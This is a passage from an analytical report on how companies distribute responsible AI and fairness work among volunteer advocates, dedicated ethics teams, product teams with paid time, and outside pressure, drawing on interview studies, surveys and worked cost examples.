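The result is still encouraging for advocates. Many of the advocates Duran and colleagues interviewed already used stories to get attention, and some relied on embarrassing cases that their colleagues knew from the news. The experiment suggests that a less familiar example about the listener's own product might do better, although it compared sticky stories with plain generated ones, not with news reports. Software could also produce such an example in a few minutes, saving advocates some preparation.

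### What employers would have to provide

Supporters of this view ask employers for several kinds of help, starting with formal recognition. Duran and colleagues want companies to treat advocacy as part of a person's job and reward it, which could mean including it in the targets used to rate their performance.

Advocates also want a community of practice, a group of people who do similar work and meet to share what they have learned. One interviewee's company already had one when it was about to ship its first generative AI features. Nobody there knew how to assess them, so members worked it out together and took what they learned back to their teams. Such communities can help with knowledge as well as morale. Deng and colleagues found a lack of training in more than 120 of the studies they reviewed, even among people assigned to the work. The review cites research recommending that companies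 pay for mentoring and internal communities, since many practitioners learn this work on the job.

Advocates also need training in persuasion. None of the 22 had formal training in negotiation, although they spent much of their time negotiating. Duran and colleagues suggest that companies collect and share strategies like those in the table, so that each new advocate does not have to discover them alone. Finally, advocates need a budget. One interviewee wanted to bring together people who already cared about the subject and get them enough money to build something.

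Microsoft has put part of this programme into practice on a large scale. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the company said that no single team or discipline could have met its objectives. It borrowed a model from its work on privacy, security and accessibility, with senior leaders responsible for each main business group and a large network of trained "champions" in many roles. In a March 2026 post, it still listed this network among those who implement its responsible AI rules.

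Unlike most of the advocates in the interviews, these champions are nominated by leadership teams, according to Microsoft. They come from engineering and field teams and advise colleagues "in addition to their full-time roles", which suggests that the work still comes on top of another job. Nomination gives them official standing, which many volunteers lack, but it cannot guarantee that they care.

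There is some evidence that a network of this kind brings problems to light. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of what the company calls sensitive uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026. About 30% of those came from members of its internal responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers. These figures are the company's own and cover all sensitive uses, not just fairness. The training the report highlights for the community concerns security, particularly attacks that trick AI systems with hidden instructions.

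### The danger of permanent dependence

Critics can object that supporting volunteers makes it easier to keep using them. A company that gives its advocates a mailing list, a training day and an annual award has spent very little, but it may feel less need to hire anyone and may look as if it has dealt with the problem. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues warn that without defined roles and dedicated staff, responsible AI work can come to depend on "individual goodwill". They also report that many studies describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed.

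Depending on a few people has practical disadvantages even if they are content. When an advocate changes jobs, the organisation may lose their contacts and knowledge of past cases. Advocates also have blind spots, as the interviews about anti-trafficking systems showed.

Duran and colleagues largely accept the objection. They reply that companies should support advocates now, while training product teams and giving them the resources to handle risks themselves, so that advocacy eventually becomes unnecessary.

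The reply works only if the support passes advocates' skills on to the teams they help. Negotiation training and a friendly community help advocates keep going, but do not by themselves reduce the number of teams that need them. A company could check its progress by seeing whether a team that an advocate helped with one product needs less help with the next. If the same advocate is still writing a page for the same team three years later, the critics are right about that company.

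Some of the need for advocates may never go away. Duran and colleagues point out that many cases involve difficult trade-offs and call for specialist expertise, which most product teams will not have however well they are trained. The plan also relies on senior leaders to fund it, and one interviewee said, in much stronger language, that top executives did not care at all. The interviews took place when the US political climate favoured responsible AI, and Duran and colleagues caution that advocates may face different conditions in companies eager to follow a change in politics.

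## The view that a dedicated team should own the work

A company that relies on advocates can lose much of its fairness work when one of them changes jobs. One remedy is to hire people to do it, give them a budget and write the work into their job descriptions.

One argument for a dedicated team is that its specialists get more practice. Suppose a company releases 80 AI features a year from 40 product teams. If each team tests its own features for unfairness, it does two tests a year on average. If four specialists do all the testing, each does 20, as many as a product team would do in ten years. Specialists can also keep records of past cases, so that some of their knowledge stays when one of them leaves.

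Having a dedicated team also makes it clear who is responsible for fairness work, so volunteers can hand over what they have been doing on top of their own jobs. Managers can hardly leave fairness work out of the specialists' evaluations, since they hired the specialists to do it.

### What the specialists do

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, studied what employers wanted from responsible AI staff by analysing 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewing 14 people who held responsible AI posts. Most of the postings fell into seven occupations.

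| Occupation | Postings | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Study fairness, explainability or safety and develop solutions for the company |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assess the effects of AI systems and advise on policy |
| Data scientist | 10 | Build models and test them for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | 8 | Build tools that other teams can use to find bias and other problems |
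| Manager | 7 | Bring responsible AI into product development or launch a programme |
| Director | 4 | Set the strategy for the whole company |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpret laws and policies and apply them inside the company |

Just over half of the postings were for technical specialists, and even the researchers in law or social science needed some skill in data analysis. The people who held such posts put more weight on dealing with colleagues, and often described themselves as translators and facilitators between disciplines such as statistics and law. They also had to keep justifying the work to colleagues who asked why the company should pay for an ethics assessment. People in official posts therefore still do much of the persuading that volunteers do. The postings came from North America and Europe and predate ChatGPT, so employers may want a different mix of skills now.

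In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the people who lead such work across a company. They interviewed 17 people, nearly all of them team leaders or more senior, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. One interviewee, at a global software provider, gave conference talks, ran workshops for fellow ethics owners, reviewed her company's products, and turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for deciding which customers to turn away.

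Metcalf and colleagues doubt that ethics owners can change an industry while working by its rules. They describe three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented people can handle any task, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market will reward the best solutions. An ethics owner who needs engineers' cooperation has good reason to work within these beliefs, for instance by offering a checklist or a software package that measures bias. But completing a checklist can lead people to think that no ethical work remains.

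They compare the danger to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained it. Engineers and managers at NASA conscientiously followed their risk procedures, and over the years this led them to carry on despite repeated signs of trouble. A fairness team could similarly approve a product with an error gap of 3 percentage points because the last one had a gap of 2, and then approve a gap of 4, without any single decision looking reckless.

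### Teams that exist without changing much

By 2022 many of these posts had existed for several years. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) asked how the posts worked in practice. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible AI initiatives at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They did not watch anyone at work inside a company. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

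Their explanation relies on decoupling, an idea from the sociology of organisations that describes a gap between the structures an organisation announces and what it does day to day. For example, a head teacher may introduce a new method to improve a school but seldom visit classrooms to see whether teachers use it.

A company that announces a fairness review for every product can fall short in two ways. Product teams may skip the review, or they may all attend but never change a product, so that the company follows its policy to no effect. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second problem, because its results are hard to measure and because the demand for fairness comes from outside, while the company's own priority is releasing products.

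One interviewee, a director given the name Siva in the study, worked outside responsible AI. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are weak evidence, but a team that product managers have never heard of is unlikely to be changing their products.

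Ali and colleagues call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs", people who try to establish a new practice inside an organisation by winning allies, without the power to order it. Some succeed, and Ali and colleagues do not conclude that the dedicated teams are just for show. An interviewee called Dave would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. But the outcome depends on personalities and internal politics. Like the volunteer advocates, ethics entrepreneurs put more effort into product teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that did not. This suggests that hiring specialists won't by itself bring help to the teams that least want it.

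### How the company's risk becomes one person's

A company that releases an unfair product risks bad publicity or a lawsuit. The interviews suggest how an employee ends up carrying much of that risk instead.

Product teams tended to consult the specialists after training a model and shortly before launch, which often led to friction. Suppose a speech recognition system has too few recordings of people with Scottish accents. At the design stage, the team can fix this by adding those speakers to its data order. Two weeks before launch, it has to find new speakers, retrain the model, repeat the tests and probably miss the date. The specialist's advice is the same in both cases, but giving it late makes them the person holding everyone up. Some engineers complain in turn that fairness teams' advice arrives late and is less clear than that of legal teams.

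The specialist then has no authority to delay the launch. Product managers controlled the time and money for collecting new data or running a fairness test, and senior leaders set their deadlines. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of someone's launch.

The burden of proof also fell on the specialists. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow some features down to reduce harm, and had to show that the company would lose more money if it left them alone. He never saw strong enough evidence of this while he was there.

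Without authority, the staff had to be persuasive and likeable. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, needed engineers' help but had to avoid contacting them too often. Kate, who had held similar jobs, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach can work well for small requests, but asking a team to postpone a launch presumably uses up a lot of goodwill, and the specialist will need the same people's help on the next product.

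Reorganisations then destroy the relationships this work depends on. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what the company had already tried. A specialist may spend half a year getting to know the engineers on a product before the company moves them elsewhere. A written rule that every product needs a review would survive a reorganisation much better than personal relationships do.

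Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because, if a serious problem came up close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would in effect have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He said companies put this pressure on people who are often not senior enough to make such decisions.

Ali and colleagues found that workers from marginalised backgrounds were more exposed. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most invested in the work as a vocation often belonged to marginalised groups, and that the work "hits differently" for someone who has experienced discrimination. She often felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening anywhere in the company. Some of the hostility she met reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, and she felt that in her position she had to answer it graciously. Many interviewees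 also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

This evidence is testimony. The researchers did not compare how often workers from different groups lost promotions or left, and Dave, who left, is a white man. Still, the explanation is plausible. If people speak up more often because a harm affects their own group, and meet more hostility when they do, they will suffer more of the consequences even if the company's rules are the same for everyone.

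### Cuts, mergers and small teams

A company can also abolish a dedicated team. Wired reported in November 2022 that Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, had fired its ethical AI team, which Rumman Chowdhury had directed. Formal status makes a team vulnerable because a new owner can find it on an organisation chart and quickly remove it, whereas an informal network of advocates has no budget to cut. Microsoft also cut a team in this period but kept its company-wide rules, its network of champions and its reviews of sensitive uses.

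Other companies have attached the work to an existing department, and IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes several. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy functions had worked together for almost five years before the company brought them together in 2022 as a central AI governance programme. IBM gave the job to its Chief Privacy Office, later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The recruitment company Randstad has no independent AI governance function but has freed some employees to take on specific AI governance roles.

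The same report has the most detailed staffing figures, from a survey of 671 people in spring 2024. The figures cover AI governance, which includes legal compliance and security as well as fairness. Very few organisations had a stand-alone AI governance department.

| Department with main responsibility | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
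| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, so the survey probably overstates the share that privacy departments hold. The survey also found that most AI governance teams were small. Only 10 of the 671 respondents said their organisation would need no more staff for AI governance over the next year, and 64% called its budget insufficient. Yet only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional. IAPP suggests that employers were drawing on staff from related departments.

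One of the best arguments for a dedicated team is that it relieves people who do fairness work on top of another job. That argument is weaker if a company takes the work from a volunteer in a product team and adds it to a privacy lawyer's workload, because this mostly shifts the strain from one person to another. Over 80% of privacy professionals had duties added to their existing jobs, according to *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024). These professionals do at least have an official mandate and a relevant background.

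The departments taking over this work may also be shrinking. In January 2026 ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, reported that the median privacy team had fallen from eight people to five in a year, and that half of its respondents expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months.

Companies' plans for new teams may also overstate what they go on to build. In 2023 IAPP reported that 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. Stand-alone departments were rare in 2024, which suggests that many of those functions were a few people inside another department, or never appeared. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) counted one AI governance job posting for every seven for people who build AI. Vanta sells compliance software, so it benefits if companies seem short of governance staff. The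 ratio is also not obviously too low, since one specialist can serve several teams.

### Powers that would make a difference

Making a team larger will not remove the difficulties its staff face if they cannot delay a launch. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted senior leaders to require reviews early in development, set aside time and people for them, and let ethics staff insist on changes before a launch.

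The evidence most directly supports early involvement. Interviewees described good experiences when they joined a project at the idea or design stage, when their suggestions could still shape it. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. Interviewees who had this process usually liked it, and one said it caught problems that might otherwise have been missed. Most had no similar process and said they were worse placed than colleagues in privacy and security, whose checks were compulsory.

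Boston Consulting Group starts even earlier. It says in the IAPP report that it makes an initial assessment of the risks before a project begins, and that its Responsible AI Council, made up of senior executives, reviews every high-risk case. At Mastercard, a council of senior leaders reviews anything that its AI governance team considers potentially high-risk.

A right to stop a release would go further, because it would reverse the burden of proof. James's team had to prove that a feature would cost the company money. If the team could withhold approval, the product manager would have to show that the feature was safe enough. The product manager would also have a strong reason to consult the specialists early, since a refusal two weeks before launch would be very expensive. Teams might then rarely need to use this power.

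There is almost no direct evidence on whether having a dedicated team own the work is effective. The accounts of Mastercard, Boston Consulting Group and IBM describe councils and boards but give no example of a product that any of these bodies held back. They may have done so, since Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, which makes it hard for outsiders to credit a team for its successes or for other companies to learn from them.

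Some companies may be unable to stop an AI system that is already running. ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security, privacy and related work. Respondents lacked confidence that they could stop an AI system quickly in a security incident, and they were unsure who would be accountable if a system caused harm.

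It matters a great deal who can stop a release. Dave already felt that the decision rested on him in practice, and giving a junior specialist a formal veto would add to that pressure. A committee or a senior executive can take the blame more easily, as long as the specialist who raises the concern has some protection against retaliation. Even then, decision-makers can give in to complaints, as British police chiefs did when they reversed their order for a higher face-search threshold.

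A reporting line to senior management should help with this, and the IAPP survey offers some indirect evidence. Where the most senior person working on AI governance was a senior vice-president, 71% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% overall. Organisations with an AI governance committee were also less likely to complain of an unclear mandate. But richer companies tend to have both more vice-presidents and better compliance departments, and confidence about obeying a law is a poor measure of whether products treat people fairly. Rank alone does not seem to be enough, since companies that made a top executive directly responsible for AI governance tended to have less developed programmes. IAPP's explanation is that organisations just starting out use this arrangement by default.

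Metcalf and colleagues warn that procedures can backfire in an organisation that has not changed its priorities, and cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin on chief risk officers and risky derivatives. A product manager who knows that a fairness team will check everything may feel free to stop looking for problems. The team would then need to find every problem itself, often in products it knows less well than the people who built them do.

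Siva was making an excuse when he said that a small team cannot keep auditing every product, but he was right. In the example of 80 features a year, each of the four specialists has about two and a half weeks per feature, including meetings, holidays and any repeat tests. If the company doubles its output and the team stays the same size, that falls to little more than a week. Even a team with a veto will have to choose which products to examine closely and rely on product teams to notice and report problems in the rest.

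## The view that fairness work should be part of every job, with paid time

If product teams have to look out for problems anyway, their members could do much of the fairness work themselves, during paid hours. A company that adopted this view could keep its specialists, but product teams would do the routine work of choosing data, testing for gaps between groups and fixing the problems they find.

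One argument for this view is that the people who make the design choices should answer for them. An engineer who decides which inputs a model uses can weigh fairness while the decision is still easy to change. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders in the United States comply with laws against discrimination in credit. Many lenders separated model building from fairness work, with one group building the models and another testing them for bias. Only the testers could see data on race or ethnicity, because the lenders did not want a modeller to put it into a model.

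Some lenders also hid the test results from the modellers. One engineer said that when a model did badly, the testers told the modellers to change it, but the modellers did not know how. A common fix in lending is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups narrows. If a model has 60 inputs, a modeller who can't see the results has to send each of the 60 variants to another team and wait, instead of comparing them directly and picking the best.

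Interviewees thought this separation might have worked when models were small and simple, but said it seriously hampered work on larger ones. A lawyer said that ideally the builders would test for bias as they worked, since explaining a model to another team takes a long time. One engineer had struggled to get the testers to talk to people from the business side at all, and left the company partly for that reason.

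Some lenders have begun to move bias testing to the teams that build the models. At one, the team builds the best-performing model it can, then stops and tests it for bias. Another gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could work out indirectly which inputs track race.

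All the interviewees at regulated lenders still described a dedicated fair-lending unit. The evidence therefore supports moving the tests closer to the people who build the models, but not doing without specialists. The evidence is also about delay and frustration, and Black and colleagues did not measure whether the new arrangements produced fairer models.

The other argument is that nobody should have to do a whole team's fairness work, as some volunteers now do. One engineer in the 2023 study by Deng et al. was frustrated by coworkers who kept "dodging responsibility for fairness work". If the work is a paid part of everyone's job, no single person has to chase the others, and it continues when someone resigns.

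### How a company can build the work into ordinary jobs

The simplest way to provide paid time is to reserve a set share of working hours. Ten people on 40-hour weeks work 400 hours in total. If the company reserves 30 of those for fairness, the manager must limit other work to 370 hours. If the manager still plans 400 hours of other work, people will do the fairness work in the evenings or drop it.

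Reserved hours also need specific tasks, so fairness has to appear in the project plan. One product manager in the 2023 study arranged for the product team to supply a fairness requirement at every step of building a model, and for the engineers to supply a guideline for implementing it. The plan for a speech recognition system might give one named engineer eight hours to compare error rates for five accents by a certain date. A subject-matter expert in the same study described teams that instead discuss fairness "almost like an empty gesture at the beginning of each season".

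Deng and colleagues suggest that companies write job descriptions for people who take on fairness work. Written duties protect people who want to do this work, because a manager can hardly dismiss part of a job description as a personal interest. However, in their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

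Training is supposed to supply that expertise. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, quality testers and security specialists. Their familiarity with ethical principles and with ways of reducing risk varied by role and region, so a single course for everyone would probably be too basic for some people and too hard for others. The 2026 review suggests that staff also need help communicating across roles. Engineers often struggle to explain the results of a fairness test to designers and managers, while people trained in law or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can use. Training can still work. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers explicitly supported learning the tools.

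A funded part-time role combines several of these instruments. One member of each team spends, say, half the week on fairness, and the manager cuts their other work by the same amount. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* suggests adding roles inside technical teams so that fairness specialists and engineers come to share a vocabulary, but it does not test the idea.

### Engineers who already had some time

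The best evidence on time allocation comes from the same study, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. The researchers interviewed 11 engineers and scientists at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 built recommender systems, which select the videos, products or posts each user sees.

The participants each spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, compared with more than half on building and checking models. Ten per cent of a 40-hour week is four hours, so a team of ten people who each spent that much would put the equivalent of one full-time job into fairness, which is more than many companies provide. The participants may have spent much less, since the researchers report only the upper limit.

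Their comments help explain why most were neutral about having more time. One wished for more but understood the current split of their time, since work on metrics the company considered important had more impact. Another said there was no incentive to spend half the week removing bias, because the harm from a platform they had previously worked on was "not so 'bad'".

All 11 felt a personal interest in fairness and were explicitly required to assess and improve it in their models. They also had some time for this work, but it still came second to keeping the system running.

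The practitioners spent much of their limited time on work that others had probably done before. In a typical project, they wrote more than five new fairness metrics, even though they usually started from old ones. Half had trouble reusing their company's metrics because colleagues had left code and comments but no explanation of the context. One engineer had looked for useful research but lacked the time to search properly. Others faced thousands of user groups and could not check them all. Extra hours would help with some of this, but a company might gain more by paying someone to document its existing metrics properly.

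All the companies had fairness teams, but these usually got involved only after the engineers had released a model for testing on real users. By then the engineers were on call to deal with faults. Some of the fairness teams' advice concerned designs that had already changed, and some used terms from psychology or communication that the engineers didn't know. Most engineers could decide for themselves whether to follow the advice. One engineer said their team would normally remove a single input if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. This approach favours easy fixes, even when harder ones matter more.

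The engineers got on much better with legal teams, which were involved from the start, when the engineers asked for data. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'," one said. The engineers also knew the reasons for a refusal. Several wanted the same kind of guidance on fairness.

For people in this position, raising the share of time for fairness work from 10% to 15% would probably produce more late, easy fixes. Earlier advice and clearer instructions might achieve more without any extra hours. However, the instructions can't always be as clear as a lawyer's ban on using a data field. No such rule can settle how often a music service should recommend unknown singers to listeners who prefer famous ones. The researchers doubt that fairness rules could ever work as rigidly as legal ones.

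The interviews included nobody from the legal or fairness teams, who might have described engineers ignoring good advice. The researchers also suspect that people who agreed to take part cared more about fairness than most. If so, other engineers may want extra time even less than the participants, who were neutral about it.

### Dividing 30 hours among ten people

In a hypothetical team, ten people work 400 paid hours a week, and their product needs 30 hours of fairness work a week.

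| Arrangement | Heaviest individual load | Load on each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One volunteer | 30 hours | None | 30 hours |
| Even split | 3 hours | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| Even split plus an hour of weekly training each | 4 hours | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| Half-time role | 20 hours | About 1 hour 7 minutes | 30 hours |

A volunteer who does 30 hours of fairness work on top of a 40-hour job works 70 hours a week. Fitting that work into the normal week leaves only 10 hours for the job on which the company judges them. Volunteering looks free only because the employer doesn't pay for the extra hours.

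The even split takes 7.5% of everyone's week, which would not overload anyone. But people get little practice, and their time comes in small pieces. A test that takes nine hours would use up one person's fairness time for three weeks, and by then the model may have changed. A weekly half-hour meeting of all ten people to share out tasks would also use five of the 30 hours.

Training adds ten hours a week, which raises the even split from 30 hours to 40, or 10% of the team's paid time. Over a working year of 46 weeks, the training takes 460 hours, or about eleven and a half weeks of one person's time. If the company offers the training but caps the total at 30 hours a week, only 20 remain for the work itself, and a third of it goes undone. The team could probably cut the training after the first few months.

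With the half-time role, one person does two-thirds of the work and gets nearly seven times as much weekly practice as anyone does under the even split. That person could finish the nine-hour test in under half of their weekly fairness time. Training also takes less time, at 4 hours 15 minutes a week in total, with two hours for the half-time person and a quarter of an hour for each of the others. But the work largely stops when the half-time person is on holiday, although the other nine should know enough to keep urgent tasks going.

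Any of these arrangements is harder for small companies. Testing a speech recognition system for accents takes about as long at a company with three engineers as at one with three hundred. If three engineers split the same 30 hours, each would spend 10 hours, or a quarter of the week. Deng and colleagues report in the 2026 review that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work, partly because the start-ups are struggling to survive.

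### When everyone's job becomes nobody's

A common objection is that people do less when they share a duty, because each assumes someone else has dealt with it. In IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?*, the writer describes asking large audiences who in an organisation should be accountable for the results of its AI. The three most common answers were "no one", "we don't use AI" and "everyone", all of which the writer considers wrong.

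There is good evidence for this worry among product managers. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Some interviewees, usually at larger and more specialised organisations, took no action on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One said there were so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

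In earlier studies, engineers, designers and ethics staff tended to see product managers as the decision-makers, but the product managers in this study looked to more senior managers for ethical decisions. Everyone in such a company may sincerely believe that someone else is responsible.

The survey responses suggest that training alone won't fix this. About 43% of respondents had taken training in ethical or responsible AI, but only 30% had tested for fairness or bias, and 20% had taken none of the listed actions. Some caution is necessary, because people could take part if they only used generative AI in their everyday work, and many of them would have had no product to test. Still, 77% said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team, by far the most common complaint.

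The technology organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had spent heavily on templates and coaching, which on paper gave everyone a share of the work. But in the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing, and client deadlines took priority. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were compulsory.

Supporters of spreading the work can reply that sharing fails when it is vague. If the plan says only that "the team will check for bias", nobody has a reason to start. An even split can instead be ten named tasks of three hours each, with dates, so that everyone can see which one is late. One person in a half-time role can keep the list.

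The survey offers some support for being specific. Respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI, or leaders committed to responsibility, were more likely to report each practice on the list. For leadership commitment, the odds were roughly two to four times as high. For example, if 20% of people without committed leaders test for bias (odds of 1 to 4), tripling the odds would give 3 to 4, or about 43%. But companies that already test for bias may also be more likely to write policies and appoint committed leaders, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the leaders and policies caused.

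Smith and colleagues conclude that companies are likely to repeat the problem if they make product teams responsible without defining roles and aligning incentives. They also cite a study of German start-ups by Sloane and Zakrzewski, in which ethical practices succeeded because staff treated them as both an individual and a collective responsibility. Those firms could draw on habits of group decision-making that are well established in German companies. A company without such habits would have to build them, which takes longer than changing a job description.

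A part-time role carries the same danger to a lesser degree, because the other nine people may decide that fairness is now the half-time person's job. One safeguard is to give the nine the tasks that only they can do. For example, the engineer who built the model retrains it, and the designer who knows the customers interviews them. The half-time person plans the tests and follows up on the results.

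### Agreeing on what the work is

A team whose members all care about fairness and have time for it may still disagree about what to do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel studied people working on systems to combat human trafficking, partly because almost everyone in that field wants to end exploitation, and found that these people still had different ideas of responsible action. Investigators tend to value detection, evidence and prosecution, while organisations that support survivors put safety and care first. Firms that check supply chains focus more on managing risk and keeping records for auditors.

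Suppose software flags an advertisement as a possible sign of trafficking. An investigator may want to preserve it as evidence, a support worker may worry that a police visit would endanger the woman in the advertisement, and a compliance officer may want proof that the company responded. If each of them had three paid hours a week for fairness work, they could all work conscientiously and still undermine one another.

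When everyone on a product team does some fairness work, the team can still miss a problem. Suppose ten people build a service that recommends job advertisements. The data scientist checks that the predictions are equally accurate for men and women, the designer replaces stereotyped pictures, and an engineer removes gender from the data. Nobody checks whether women see fewer well-paid jobs than men, because each person has already done what they think fairness requires.

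The team therefore has to spend some of the paid time agreeing on the goal before dividing up the tasks. A one-hour meeting of all ten people takes ten hours of paid time, a third of the weekly budget in the example, so the team could hardly hold one every week. A meeting every four weeks would take an average of two and a half hours a week. If the members still disagree afterwards, someone with authority over the product has to choose, or the members are likely to go back to their own versions of the task.

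## The view that companies will not share the burden without outside pressure

Every arrangement described so far depends on managers to credit the advocate's hours, give the dedicated team a say over launches, or take other work out of the product team's plan. Managers can also reverse these decisions, as some did when they cut their ethics teams. The most sceptical view is that the work falls on a few people because companies gain from speed and leave the burden of caution to whoever objects, so reforms inside a company last only while they suit it.

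Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns down 500 good applicants from one group. Each pays £400 more to borrow elsewhere, so together they lose £200,000. The lender loses only the £50 profit it would have made on each loan, or £25,000 in all. Fixing the model costs £60,000. The fix is well worth making if everyone's losses count, but it would leave the lender £35,000 worse off. An employee who argues for it is asking a manager to lose money, and may get a worse evaluation as a result, even if the manager isn't callous.

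Outside pressure is supposed to change that calculation. If leaving the model alone carries a 10% chance of a £500,000 fine, the lender's expected loss rises by £50,000, to a total of £75,000. Fixing the model then becomes cheaper, and the employee's case for it is much easier to make.

### What happens to people who object

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about their ethical concerns without suggesting any. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. People took part because they had a concern, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are. Many of the concerns had little to do with fairness, and the most frequent were military uses (17 respondents) and privacy (14). The researchers also examined what happened after someone noticed a problem, and found that concerns were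 harder to resolve the more they called the employer's business into question.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounding down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have denied some people insurance | A manager threatened to fire the engineer, who quit |
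| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The contractor left and doubted that the others could put the model into use |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The same engineer raised the first two concerns. Everybody wanted the crane simulations to be right because there had been several well-publicised accidents. In the insurance case, the people at risk were homeowners whom the client had little reason to please. Rounding a latitude down to two decimal places can move a house by up to 1.1 kilometres, which could easily put it on the wrong side of a flood boundary. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, suggested that the software return a third answer, "check further", for properties near the line. The client told him she didn't care. He also said he found it easier to speak up with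 a client he trusted, so incentives may not explain the whole difference between the two cases.

Sympathy from a manager did not always help. Another engineer objected to an app that would track employees' locations, mostly through their own phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager shared the concern but refused because the change was too much work.

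People's private circumstances affected whether they felt able to object. One interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Another explained that Indian engineers on US work visas who lose a job may have to find a new one very quickly or leave the country. An employer that relies on people to object is therefore relying on those who can risk being fired, and even they may suffer for it. The engineer who had received the insurance money left more than one job over ethical concerns, and was once so distressed that he threw up in the car park before work.

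A larger survey suggests that many developers feel uneasy about their work but far fewer would object. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position.

The company also has a lot of control over what counts as a harm. Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including one with a virtual reality engineer who also appears in the 2023 study. She was the only woman of colour on her team, and the device showed her hands as white. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that people with one hand could use, and cited research suggesting that such features bring users back. The team replied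 that nobody had asked for it, meaning no paying customers had, and made the hands grey.

Other interviewees found it easier to get ethics work taken seriously when they made it look like engineering. One team automated much of its model cards because an engineer worried that two people might answer the questions differently. Widder argues that this approach wins respect for ethics work but neglects harms that people know from experience and cannot easily put into numbers. A company that decides which evidence counts can reject many complaints without weighing them. An outside body such as a court or regulator can at least apply a definition of harm that the company did not choose.

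Profit is probably not the whole explanation. An interviewee in the 2023 study who worked on an aid project said its goals had more to do with keeping refugees out of Europe, as donors wanted, than with the refugees. The anti-trafficking workers Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed also saw some of their concerns narrowed, deferred or dropped. The argument from power still applies to such organisations, but the pressure on them comes from funders and institutional priorities as much as from a market.

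### What has led companies to act

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had led companies to give responsible AI more priority in the past. In mid-2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, which ranged in size from fewer than 100 employees to more than 50,000. All the interviewees had some insight into or control over how their company set its priorities.

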